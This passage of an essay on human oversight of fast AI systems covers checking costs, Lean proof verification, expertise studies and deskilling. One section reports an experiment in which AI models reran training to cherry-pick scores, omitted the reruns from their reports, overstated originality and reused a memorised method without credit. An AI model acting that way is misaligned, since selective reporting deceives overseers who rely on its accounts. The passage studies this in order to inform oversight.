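In his essay on Christiano, Wentworth objects to delegation more broadly. He writes that if he picked a random object in his house and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find it was bad in ways he had not noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to remove faults that buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects safety research that people outsource to AI to have hidden faults for the same reason.

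A defender of Christiano's view replied that Wentworth was arguing against a different claim. A refrigerator may well have faults that its owner never discovers, but the owner would do much worse trying to build one. The undiscovered faults show that checking isn't easy, but to show that it is no easier than producing, Wentworth would have to argue that people could build a better refrigerator from scratch with less effort than it takes to find the faults in this one.

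Both sides may be right about the claim each defends. For someone deciding whether to delegate at all, it is enough that checking is easier than producing. An overseer facing a speed gap needs more, because the time she has for each check depends on how fast the machine produces work, not on how fast she could do the task herself.

### How easy checking has to be

Suppose a person would take T hours to produce an item and takes a fraction c of that time to check one. If the machine works k times as fast as the person, an item arrives every T/k hours and each check takes cT hours. A single overseer keeps up only if the check is no longer than the interval between items. That means cT ≤ T/k, or

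c × k ≤ 1.

T cancels out, so the result is the same whether an item is an hour's work or a month's. For one overseer, G/H equals c × k, which is also the number of overseers needed to check everything.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 |
| c = 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
| c = 1 | 5 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose a person can check a piece of work in a tenth of the time it takes to produce it, so c = 0.1. If the machine works five times as fast as a person (k = 5), checking takes up half of the overseer's day. At ten times, checking fills the whole day, with no slack for uneven arrivals. At a hundred times, the company needs ten overseers, or one overseer who checks a tenth of the items. k has to include the output of all copies of the machine, so twenty agents that each work five times as fast as a person have a combined k of 100.

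The same formula applies to the programmer with 47 batches waiting. If she could write 200 lines a day herself and can check 2,000, c is 0.1. Her AI system writes 96,000 lines in an eight-hour day, so k is 480 and c × k is 48. She checks code ten times faster than she writes it, but she can still check only one batch in 48.

"Checking is easier than producing" means only that c, the time she needs to check work as a fraction of the time she needs to produce it, is less than 1. If c were 0.9, the overseer would fall behind any machine more than about 11% faster than she is. As long as she checks everything, she can deliver work at most 1/c times as fast as she could produce it alone. When c is 0.1, that is a tenfold gain and a good reason to delegate. But once the machine is ten times as fast as she is, making it faster gains her nothing unless checking gets faster too. For her to keep up,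 c has to halve each time the machine's speed doubles.

Rejecting unclear work also takes time. If the overseer sends back half of what she checks, each item she accepts takes two checks on average, and the most she can deliver falls from ten times her own pace to five times. She loses less if she can quickly see that something is too unclear to accept.

### What a check consists of

The size of c depends mostly on what the overseer has to do. Sometimes she can just run a test. A computer can check a sudoku solution or whether a program has sorted a list correctly, and the same test works for thousands of items. She only spends time setting up the test and reading the result, so c can be tiny. Much of AI systems' measured success is on tasks of this kind, partly because they are the easiest to measure. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmarks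 often include only tasks that researchers can easily grade. Grading AI systems on the regular work of Epoch AI, a research organisation, took more effort.

Other checks amount to doing the work again. Suppose an agent reads 500 contracts and reports that twelve of them contain an unusual penalty clause. A lawyer can confirm the twelve in minutes. To find out whether the agent missed any, she has to read the other 488, so c is close to 1. Checking a claim that something is absent, such as the claim that a program has no security holes, often means repeating the search in this way.

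People can check some work only by waiting for its results. If a change in a shop's prices takes a month to show up in its sales, an agent that makes ten changes a day will have made about 300 before the first result comes in. Waiting uses none of the overseer's working hours, so the formula misses this delay. Even when the outcome is known, its cause may not be. Wentworth imagines a hundred people who each build one part of a product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, none of them can tell whether their own part caused the failure without a large and expensive investigation.

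Finally, someone may have to judge whether the machine did the right thing, rather than whether it did something correctly. Wentworth imagines an AI system that gives him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best one for him. He says he could not check it because he doesn't understand his own values well enough to tell whether the proof makes correct assumptions about them. He sees the same problem with code from a contractor. Tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but writing the specification can be as much work as writing the program.

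Most jobs combine several of these. A pull request might pass its automated tests in seconds and still take a reviewer an hour to decide whether the change is a good idea, so faster tests would barely reduce c for that pull request.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics ought to be the best case for slow overseers, because a computer can do much of the checking. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. There are too many steps for this to be practical by hand, so mathematicians use a proof checker such as Lean, and no person has to read a proof that Lean accepts.

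Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, described how quick checking can be in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a post on his blog, Xena. In July 2026 a colleague sent him a 12-page paper in which OpenAI's model Sol settled a 60-year-old question of Alexander Grothendieck's with a counterexample. Buzzard refused to read AI-written mathematics in ordinary prose and asked for a Lean version. Four hours later, Anthropic's model Fable had written one that was 1,076 lines long. Buzzard needed less than five minutes to confirm that Lean accepted the proof and that the theorem was stated correctly.

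Buzzard had once spent a week working hard on that question. Five minutes is 1/480 of a 40-hour week, so c was at most about 0.002, and he could have kept up with a machine several hundred times faster than himself. Few people could have checked the proof so quickly. Buzzard knows both Lean and the subject, and the theorem used only concepts from mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, whose definitions people have already checked with care.

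AI systems have worked fast enough to require a c that low. In June, Sol wrote 1.2 million lines of Lean in three weeks while formalising another result. Mathlib has 2.3 million lines and took nine years to write. Measured in lines per week, Sol was about 80 times as fast as the whole community that built mathlib, although Buzzard found some of Sol's code horrible.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what people think it means. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives an example of Lean code that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. This offers some protection against such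 errors, but none if the statement is true and weaker than the author intended.

Reading a statement takes longer when its definitions are new. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Reading them would take about 19 hours at 300 lines an hour, the speed assumed earlier for ordinary code, and definitions in advanced algebra surely take longer. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. He thought the best evidence that they were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem with them.

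Even running the checker can be difficult. Buzzard was working on a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem when Anthropic finished one first, as he writes in Xena's *FLT* (2026). Anthropic's proof ran to 13 million lines, and his own computer ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

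### How long the people took

A better-documented check took weeks. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026). Physicists use theories of this type to describe forces between subatomic particles, and the problem was to show that one of them makes mathematical sense. The written proof is 1,147 pages long (Lausson, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*, 2026). OpenAI gave it and a Lean version to a committee of five physicists.

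On 3 November, the committee was still comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean proof with the standard ones (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). On 9 November, it announced that it would publish the Lean proof, though part was still missing (Lausson, 2026, *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI*). On 25 November, it said it had finished checking OpenAI's first submission.

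In that last statement, Douglas and colleagues wrote that a computer settles whether such a proof is valid, and that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". At first it was not quite the one announced, because OpenAI's formal theorem was slightly too weak to show that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Lean had correctly verified the theorem, but a reader who relied on that check would have misjudged what the theorem established. The committee had to devise stronger tests, which the submission then passed.

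The check took about a month. The committee did not publish the hours its members spent, but even five people working full time for a month would be a small effort compared with the decades physicists and mathematicians had spent on the problem. So c was probably very low here too. The difficulty comes from the arrival rate, since at a month per result such a committee could check twelve a year.

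OpenAI released 722 papers on 6 October. According to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), its models worked for an average of three hours on each. Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of those the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code always stated the main theorem. It had supplied some code with each paper, and anyone who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "Lean has checked the result" was making an assumption.

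By 12 November, five weeks after the release, nobody had systematically carried out the checks that Buzzard recommends, although he had no reason to expect failures. If each theorem took the five minutes he spent on Grothendieck's question, one person could have checked all 290 in three or four working days, but many would take much longer. A low c makes it possible for people to keep up, but somebody still has to do the checking.

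### A true theorem with an unchecked explanation

A formal proof also doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) studied cases in which an AI system translates a written argument into Lean. The system succeeds when Lean accepts the result, so it can change the argument along the way. They found formal proofs that did not correspond to the written ones, including in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. The theorem can still be sound in such a case, but a mathematician who studies the written version may be learning an argument that nobody has checked.

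Bastounis and colleagues also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than deciding whether programs halt. This theorem is less worrying than the actual mistranslations, because Christiano's answer to Wentworth applies here too. Nobody needs a method that works on every possible text, and an editor can send an ambiguous paper back to its author.

Humans may never read most of a formal proof. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes how a mathematician at Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November, publishing four pages of explanation and a Lean archive of 17 million lines. At 300 lines an hour, one person would need about 27 years to read the archive.

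Lean lets people check a proof without understanding it, and some mathematicians see this as a loss. Benjamin Friedman, writing in Proofs and Prompts, believes results that Lean has verified but calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know that the results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a remark by the mathematician William Thurston that the product of mathematics is "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves.

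An overseer who only needs to know whether a theorem is true doesn't need that understanding. But she does need it to decide what to do with the theorem, and a proof checker doesn't help her gain it any faster. Most of the work that agents do also lacks a precise statement to check against. A proof checker could confirm that a function deletes customer records after thirty days, but not that thirty days is the right period.

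### Research reports that leave things out

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new method for the later stages of training an AI model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a method from a recent human-written paper that neither model had seen.

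Neither model's method came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of it. That figure fell to 15% after the researchers accounted for the method making training much slower and excluded gains that broke the spirit of the task. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance, contrary to its write-up.

Both models had repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary by chance from run to run, so repeating a run often enough and reporting the best score can make a useless method look good. If the variation follows a bell curve, the best of ten runs will on average beat the true score by about one and a half standard deviations. The models' transcripts show that both recognised that selecting the best run would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions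 of the model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measurements, and Sol's did not mention them.

The write-ups also made the methods sound more original than they were. They described in detail mechanisms that contributed little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had probably memorised, and didn't say so. Owen and Bye are unsure how much of the two original models' conduct was deliberate. They note that the write-ups were not directly untrue, and that the problem was what had been left out.

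The Epoch researchers found the problems, but they had to check each result, and they had the models' transcripts. A report of an experiment, unlike a finished sudoku, contains only the evidence its author chose to include, so someone with only the write-up could have understood every sentence and had little reason to suspect the reruns. To test the claimed improvement without the transcripts, that reader would have had to train the model again, which would put c close to 1, at least in processor time.

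## Can someone who has never done the work judge it?

Kevin Buzzard could check an AI-written proof in minutes partly because he did the same kind of work himself. As agents produce more of the work, more overseers will have read a lot of some kind of work but written little or none of it themselves. The third premise of the argument against oversight by reading is that such people judge work less well than people who also produce it.

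That premise concerns the kind of experience a person has, which is easy to confuse with the amount. Suppose one engineer has spent 2,000 hours reading other people's code, a second has spent 1,000 hours reading and 1,000 writing, and a newcomer has spent 100 hours on each. If the newcomer misses more bugs than the second engineer, that shows only that more experience helps. Testing the premise requires comparing the first two engineers, who have spent the same total hours. Most comparisons of experts with beginners can't test it, because the experts have both seen more and done more.

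### Learning a field by talking to its experts

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, argues that people can learn to judge work they have never done. *Studies of Expertise and Experience* (Collins, 2016) distinguishes contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work as an insider. People gain interactional expertise through long conversation with those who do the work. Collins thinks it lets them make sound technical judgments as well as talk fluently.

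Collins used himself as a test case. In 1972, he began studying physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are faint ripples in space. For about ten years from the mid-1990s, he spent more time with them than with other sociologists. He could not do their calculations, build their apparatus or contribute to their papers.

A physicist in the field sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist to find out how much Collins understood. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set was from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist. The rules favoured him somewhat. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) acknowledges that the test excluded mathematical questions and that someone edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style.

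Judging other people's answers is closer to an overseer's job than answering questions is, and a second test, in 2015, covered both. *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) reports that Collins answered eight new questions, as did three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the anonymized answers, giving each person a total out of 32.

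| Marker | Gravitational-wave physicists | Collins | Other physicists | Social scientists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 25 | 19 | 17 |
| Collins | 23 | 28 | 13 | 11 |
| Two social scientists new to the subject | 19 | 20 | 17 | 19 |

Collins could clearly tell the specialists from everyone else, while social scientists new to the subject saw almost no difference. Two physicists from other specialties, who marked the answers later, did little better than those social scientists. On this small test, years of conversation with specialists helped a judge more than a career in a neighbouring branch of physics.

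But Collins gave his own answers the highest mark. On a question about why a detector might be put underground, he was confident that he was right and the physicists were wrong. After many inquiries, he discovered that physicists had changed their minds about the main source of disturbance during the previous decade, when he was spending less time with them. He found his mistake only because he had time to investigate.

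Experiments on other groups also suggest that people can learn a great deal from conversation. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, but most sighted people have little contact with blind people. Collins reports that when each group tried to pass as the other, blind participants succeeded 86% of the time and sighted participants 13%. In *The Modified Imitation Game*, Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021) had people describe how they would cross a street, both as themselves and while imitating the other group. The researchers also concluded that people can pick up unspoken knowledge by immersion in a group that has it.

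Collins and Evans conjecture that, with enough immersion, a person could match practitioners on any test that uses language alone. They say this may be wrong, and that they didn't really believe it when they began the tests with blind people. Even if the conjecture is true, reviewing involves more than language. A physicist who sounds right may still have made a mistake in a calculation, and the first test left calculations out.

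### Watching free throws

Basketball tests judgment more directly, because every shot either goes in or misses. *Action anticipation and motor resonance in elite basketball players* (Aglioti, Cesari and colleagues, 2008) compared ten professional players, ten expert watchers and ten students who had never played. The expert watchers, five coaches and five sports journalists, watched basketball for about eight hours a week and had been involved with the game for an average of 17 years. The players trained for seven hours a week and had played for 12 years.

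Each man saw 120 clips of a professional taking free throws, half of which went in. Each clip stopped at one of ten points, from 0.43 to 1.62 seconds after the start, and the ball left the shooter's hand at 0.78 seconds. After each clip, he pressed a key for "in", "out" or "I don't know".

| | Correct | Wrong | Don't know | Correct when they chose "in" or "out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 66.7% | 3.8% | 29.5% | 95% |
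| Expert watchers | 43.8% | 16.9% | 39.3% | 72% |
| Novices | 40.4% | 10.2% | 49.4% | 80% |

The last two columns follow from the first two. Watchers chose "in" or "out" on 61% of clips and players on 71%, a difference that was not statistically significant at any clip length. But the watchers were wrong more than four times as often. Novices tended to wait until they could see the ball in flight. Watchers, like players, were more willing to answer early, but they were less accurate than the players.

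The players gave more correct answers than the watchers before the ball left the hand, when only the shooter's body could show where it would go. They did so on the shortest clips and again from 0.64 seconds up to the release. Watchers and novices did about equally well at every clip length.

After 17 years around the game, the watchers had no detectable advantage over the student novices in predicting free throws. They made more errors than the novices, but with ten people in each group that difference could be chance (P = .066), so it doesn't show that watching made people worse.

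In a second experiment, Aglioti and colleagues applied a magnetic pulse to the part of the brain that controls movement and measured how strongly muscles in the hand and forearm responded. In both players and watchers, the response was stronger while they watched basketball shots than while they watched football kicks. Only the players had a stronger response during misses than during successful shots, and this occurred at the moment of release in a muscle that moves the little finger. At that moment, the angle of the shooter's little finger was the only measured joint angle that differed between misses and successful shots.

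The researchers took this as evidence that players read a shot by partly simulating it in their own motor system. Mulligan and Hodges (2019), in *Motor simulation in action prediction; Sport specific considerations*, caution that the muscle responses may have been a by-product of watching, since watchers' muscles responded too and the responses weren't closely tied to accuracy.

The groups also differed in ways that had nothing to do with practice. The watchers were on average nine years older than the players, and professional players may have had an unusually good eye for movement before they trained. The coaches had all played, stopping an average of 9.4 years earlier, so at least half of the watchers had once done the work. Because the experiment compared current players with people who don't play now, it did not quite test the effect of never having played.

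### Do other experiments agree?

One larger experiment did not find the players' early advantage. *The effects of sport expertise and shot results* (Li and Feng, 2020) tested 30 college players, 28 recreational players and 30 non-athletes. The three groups did equally well until the ball was approaching the basket, when the college players were right 71% of the time and the non-athletes 59%.

Li and Feng made everyone choose "in" or "out". They suggest that the option to say "I don't know" had made the earlier players look better, because novices used it more, but that can't be the whole explanation. If every "don't know" in the original experiment had been a random guess between the two, the players would still have scored about 81%, compared with 65% for the novices and 63% for the watchers. A likelier reason is that Li and Feng showed six still pictures a second, while the original clips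 had about fourteen. A player who relies on the angle of a finger may need the missing frames.

Unenaka, Ikudome and colleagues (2018), in *Concurrent Imitative Movement During Action Observation Facilitates Accuracy of Outcome Prediction*, did find an early advantage for skilled players in a test with no "don't know" option. They hid the ball and stopped each clip just after release, and 12 skilled players still predicted the outcome better than 12 less-skilled students. But the misses were deliberate, and the researchers chose throws with clearly different wrist angles, so these misses were probably easier to recognize than real ones.

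Unlike those two experiments, a volleyball experiment, *Long- and short-term plastic modeling of action prediction abilities in volleyball* (2012), included expert watchers. Players and supporters both beat novices at predicting serves from the start of the ball's flight, but only players could predict them from the server's body. The researchers also assigned adolescents to practise serving or to watch. Those who practised got better at predicting from the body, while those who watched improved only at predicting from the ball.

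Rugby allows a comparison within the same team, because only one or two players take the kicks at goal. Paolini, Bazzini and colleagues (2023), in *Kicking in or kicking out?*, asked 35 kickers, 26 players who didn't kick and 64 people who didn't play rugby to predict kicks. They report that kickers outperformed their teammates, but the difference was significant only for kicks filmed from behind, not over all the clips. On the clips filmed from behind, better prediction was associated with having taken more kicks but not with having watched more matches. This supports the premise only weakly, since the researchers ran this analysis on the clips where kickers had already done better, and even the kickers' overall scores were not far above guessing.

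Baseball fits the premise less well. Hitters see thousands of pitches but rarely throw one. *Assessing the contributions of visual (hitting) and motor (pitching) experiences* compared 41 hitters with 42 pitchers, and both groups identified about 70% of pitches. Pitchers were better at telling apart two types of pitch that start at the same speed and on the same path, but otherwise the hitters, who had learned mostly by watching, did just as well. Unlike a journalist in the stands, a hitter has to act on his judgment and finds out almost at once whether he was right.

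### Learning to throw darts in the dark

Comparisons of existing experts can't rule out that people who already judge the action better are the ones who become players. To test that, researchers have to take beginners and decide who gets to practise. Mulligan and Hodges (2014), in *Throwing in the dark*, did this with darts. One group practised throwing normally. A second threw without being able to see, and learned only where each dart had landed. A third watched, and a fourth did nothing. Before and after, everyone watched clips of another person throwing, which were cut off early, and predicted which of three areas the dart would hit.

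Both throwing groups improved, and the blindfolded group did as well as the one that could see. The group that watched didn't improve, and neither did the group that did nothing. Since the blindfolded group never saw its own throws, its improvement must have come from throwing and being told where each dart landed.

In a later experiment, Mulligan, Lohse and Hodges (2016), in *Evidence for dual mechanisms of action prediction dependent on acquired visual-motor experiences*, gave the people who didn't throw a better kind of training. They learned to match throws that had been cut short with the places where the darts landed. Their predictions improved by a similar amount to those of people who had practised throwing. Without this result, the earlier experiment would be good evidence that doing a task teaches something that watching can't.

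The two groups seem to have predicted in different ways. When the throwers had to push against a gauge with their right arm while predicting, their accuracy fell by 21%, but pushing with the left arm made almost no difference. The people who had only matched throws to outcomes did about as well with either arm occupied, so they were probably not relying on an imagined throw.

In a third experiment, 40 people did both kinds of training on successive days. Those who began by watching and predicting were more accurate overall than those who began by throwing (Mulligan, Scott and Hodges, 2025, *Evidence for the dominance of visual-perceptual mechanisms of action prediction*).

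The watchers who failed to improve in 2014 only observed, while those who improved in the later experiments had to connect what they saw with what happened next. The watchers who improved also trained on material much like the final test, which must have helped. None of these experiments directly compared the two kinds of watching. Still, the results suggest that premise 3 is too broad. Beginners seem to learn little from watching without having their judgments corrected, but they can learn about as much as they would from practice if they watch, predict and then see the answer.

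Practice can also mislead. Mulligan and Hodges describe an experiment by Tomeo and colleagues, who edited videos of football penalties so that the ball did not go where the kicker's body suggested. Experienced kickers were fooled more often than goalkeepers or novices, apparently because they relied on the kicker's body movements.

### From free throws to code

All of these experiments measured predictions about bodily movement, often from clips lasting a second or two. A programmer can read a function without imagining moving her fingers, so explanations that depend on the motor system have no obvious equivalent in her work. The sports results apply to her only by analogy, so they can make it plausible that writing code makes her a better reviewer, but they can't establish it.

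Research on students learning to program is closer to the subject, though it concerns short exercises. The computing-education researchers Raymond Lister, Colin Fidge and Donna Teague tested beginners on tracing code (working out by hand what it will do), explaining its purpose, and writing it. Students who wrote code reasonably well could usually also trace and explain it, and those who couldn't trace code usually couldn't explain it. These skills therefore tend to go together in beginners, but the study doesn't show whether writing code improves reading, or whether someone who reads code fluently but never writes it would miss more bugs.

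A direct test would give two groups of programmers the same number of hours with the same kind of code. One group would write code, while the other would review code and learn after each review which bugs it had missed. Both groups would then look for known errors in new code. The dart experiments suggest that the reviewers might do quite well.

There is better evidence that people overestimate their own understanding. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and locks, then had them write out step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this initial overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. They measured confidence in understanding a mechanism, not skill at finding faults in one. Still, a reviewer who overrates her understanding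 has less reason to slow down or ask for help.

Collins and Evans think clear explanations produce a similar false confidence. Their example is an argument in 2000 between Collins and Barry Barish, then director of LIGO, a project to build gravitational-wave detectors four kilometres long. Collins suggested that Barish didn't yet know enough about noise, the unwanted disturbances that can hide a signal. Barish answered that a 40-metre prototype was already almost quiet enough, and that the new detectors would gain the rest of the sensitivity by being a hundred times longer.

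In his notes on the transcript, Collins stops there and asks readers what he should say next. He writes that anyone who can't think of a good reply has less expertise than he does, even if his clear account of the physics makes them feel they know as much. Collins had asked whether the prototype used the same optical arrangement as the full-size detectors would. It did not, and Barish agreed that a new arrangement could bring new noise, though he thought this was a hard engineering problem rather than a fundamental obstacle.

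Like the lease with no date for returning the deposit, Barish's argument had a gap that was easy to miss. Collins noticed it even though he had never built a detector, which supports his view that practice isn't essential. But he had spent years among the physicists, and he drew on the arguments of a disaffected LIGO scientist who had worked on the problem.

An AI agent's summary of its own work can be as clear as Collins's account of the physics. Before approving the work, an overseer could test herself in the same way, by asking what objection she would raise. If she can't think of one, the work may be fine, or she may not know enough to object.

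### What helps editors, referees and critics

Many people are good judges of work they could not do themselves. Editors improve novels they could not have written, and referees in their forties officiate matches between athletes half their age. Critics can recognise a poor performance of a sonata they can't play. Collins adds the managers of large scientific projects, and peer reviewers, who have rarely practised the exact methods they assess. These examples would refute premise 3 if it meant that only producers can judge.

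Some people who have never done the work can still judge it when they can see the result directly. An editor who gets bored in chapter three has found a fault just by reading. In the basketball experiment, watchers and novices made almost no errors once the ball was close to the basket. Practice mattered earlier, when the outcome was still hidden. A reviewer usually has to approve a pull request at a similarly early stage, before anyone has used the new code.

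Referees also have clear standards for what counts as a foul, so they don't need to know how to score. In some sports, officials can rewatch an incident slowly and from several angles. Jan Leike's spectators can tell who is winning a game they couldn't play, but they have a scoreboard. People who review agents' work often have no standard as clear as these.

Many judges have also done some of the work themselves. A referee may have played for a local club, and an editor has probably written a good deal, even if not a novel. Being unable to do something at the highest level is very different from never having done it. An engineer who writes ordinary code and reviews an agent's more difficult code is like the referee, so premise 3 gives less reason to worry about her than about someone who has never programmed.

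Scientific committees also depend on other people's work. Collins observed that in meetings their members discuss reports from people who have done the calculations or experiments. A manager can judge such a report without contributory expertise partly because someone with that expertise vouches for the results and can answer questions. If an agent does the work and writes the report, there may be no such person to ask about what the report leaves out. In Epoch AI's experiment, for example, the models' reports left out their reruns.

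Experts also know whom to trust. In 1996 the physicist Joseph Weber published a paper claiming to have found gravitational waves that coincided with bursts of gamma rays. To an outsider, it looked like work that could win a Nobel Prize. Collins asked around the field and found that nobody else had read it, because Weber had already lost his credibility. A code reviewer can likewise learn which colleagues tend to forget about security. She can learn an agent's habits too, but they may be different after the company changes the model.

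A speed gap first reduces the time overseers have to judge each item. It doesn't make standards vaguer or immediately erase past practice, though skills may fade if people stop using them. Overseers can look again at a recording or a file of code, but each second look delays the next item. Time may matter more to people who have learned only by watching. Mulligan and Hodges suspect that predictions learned by watching take longer than predictions learned by doing, and that athletes under pressure therefore rely on physical experience. They had not tested this, and it might not apply to code. If it does, hurrying would do the most harm to the judgment of overseers who have never written code.

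Reviewers lose feedback next, because finding out whether a verdict was right also takes time. If a reviewer spends ten minutes of every hour tracing what happened to the changes she approved last month, her checking capacity H falls by a sixth. Those ten minutes are easy to give up when a queue is waiting. She would then be much like the watchers in the first dart experiment, who saw plenty of throws and got no better at predicting them.

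## What happens to judgment when people stop doing the work

Most engineers who review agents' code today wrote code themselves for years, so they begin as competent overseers, with an advantage over the dart watchers. But reviewing takes up the time they used to spend writing code, so they may lose that advantage, and their successors may never gain it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) describes a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and asks when she would lose her feel for a strategic omission.

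Skilled people may get worse once they stop practising, which The Next Web's *Never-skilling* (2026) calls deskilling. Beginners who always have a machine's help may never become skilled, which it calls never-skilling. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Researchers have to test skilled people before and after they stop practising to find deskilling, and compare beginners who learn with and without the machine to find never-skilling.

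### Bainbridge on skills that nobody renews

Bainbridge gave two reasons to expect an operator's knowledge to fade. First, people can retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Her example was a school subject that readers had passed an exam in and ignored ever since. Second, people develop knowledge of how to run a plant only by using it and seeing whether it works. Those who learn it in a classroom without practical exercises will probably not understand or remember much of it.

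Manual skill fades too. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. After a long spell of monitoring, the experienced operator may also overshoot, which makes it hard for him to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from his own correction. He also usually takes over after something has gone wrong, when running the plant takes more skill than normal.

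In 1983, many of the people who monitored automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If later generations do lack those skills, the problem would be hard to see at first. Suppose a company replaces a tenth of its reviewers each year with people who have never worked without agents. After seven years, nearly half of its reviewers will still have learned by hand, and they may catch enough errors to hide how few the others catch.

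### Colonoscopies before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube, looking for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), and chance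 alone would rarely produce so large a difference (P = .0089).

Nobody assigned doctors at random to work with or without the system, so something else may have changed. The later patients included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but they were slightly younger, which should have lowered it. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. But Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take many more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed in ways that nobody recorded. The researchers also did not know how long the doctors had spent looking for adenomas.

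The examinations with AI also give a reason for caution. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, below the 28.4% they found before the system arrived. Either healthier patients or a loss of skill would lower both of the later figures, so the comparison can't rule out either explanation.

Even if AI caused the fall, forgetting is an unlikely reason, because these doctors had 27.6 years of experience on average and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the system's help become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. A doctor who has stopped looking hard could start again without the retraining that a lost skill would require. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination did not change.

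Two later studies found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but after adjusting for differences between patients, the study found no sign that they had gained or lost skill.

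Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors who no longer had AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect may therefore be real but temporary. The Norwegian measure would also miss a decline that affected only the smallest growths. The two results also conflict less than they first appear to. For experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, and the Polish data with a fall of between 11% and 47%.

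The other study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), covered three years at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. As Pedersen and colleagues note, doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study, so there is little support for a general claim about what AI does to experts.

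### What airline pilots kept and what they lost

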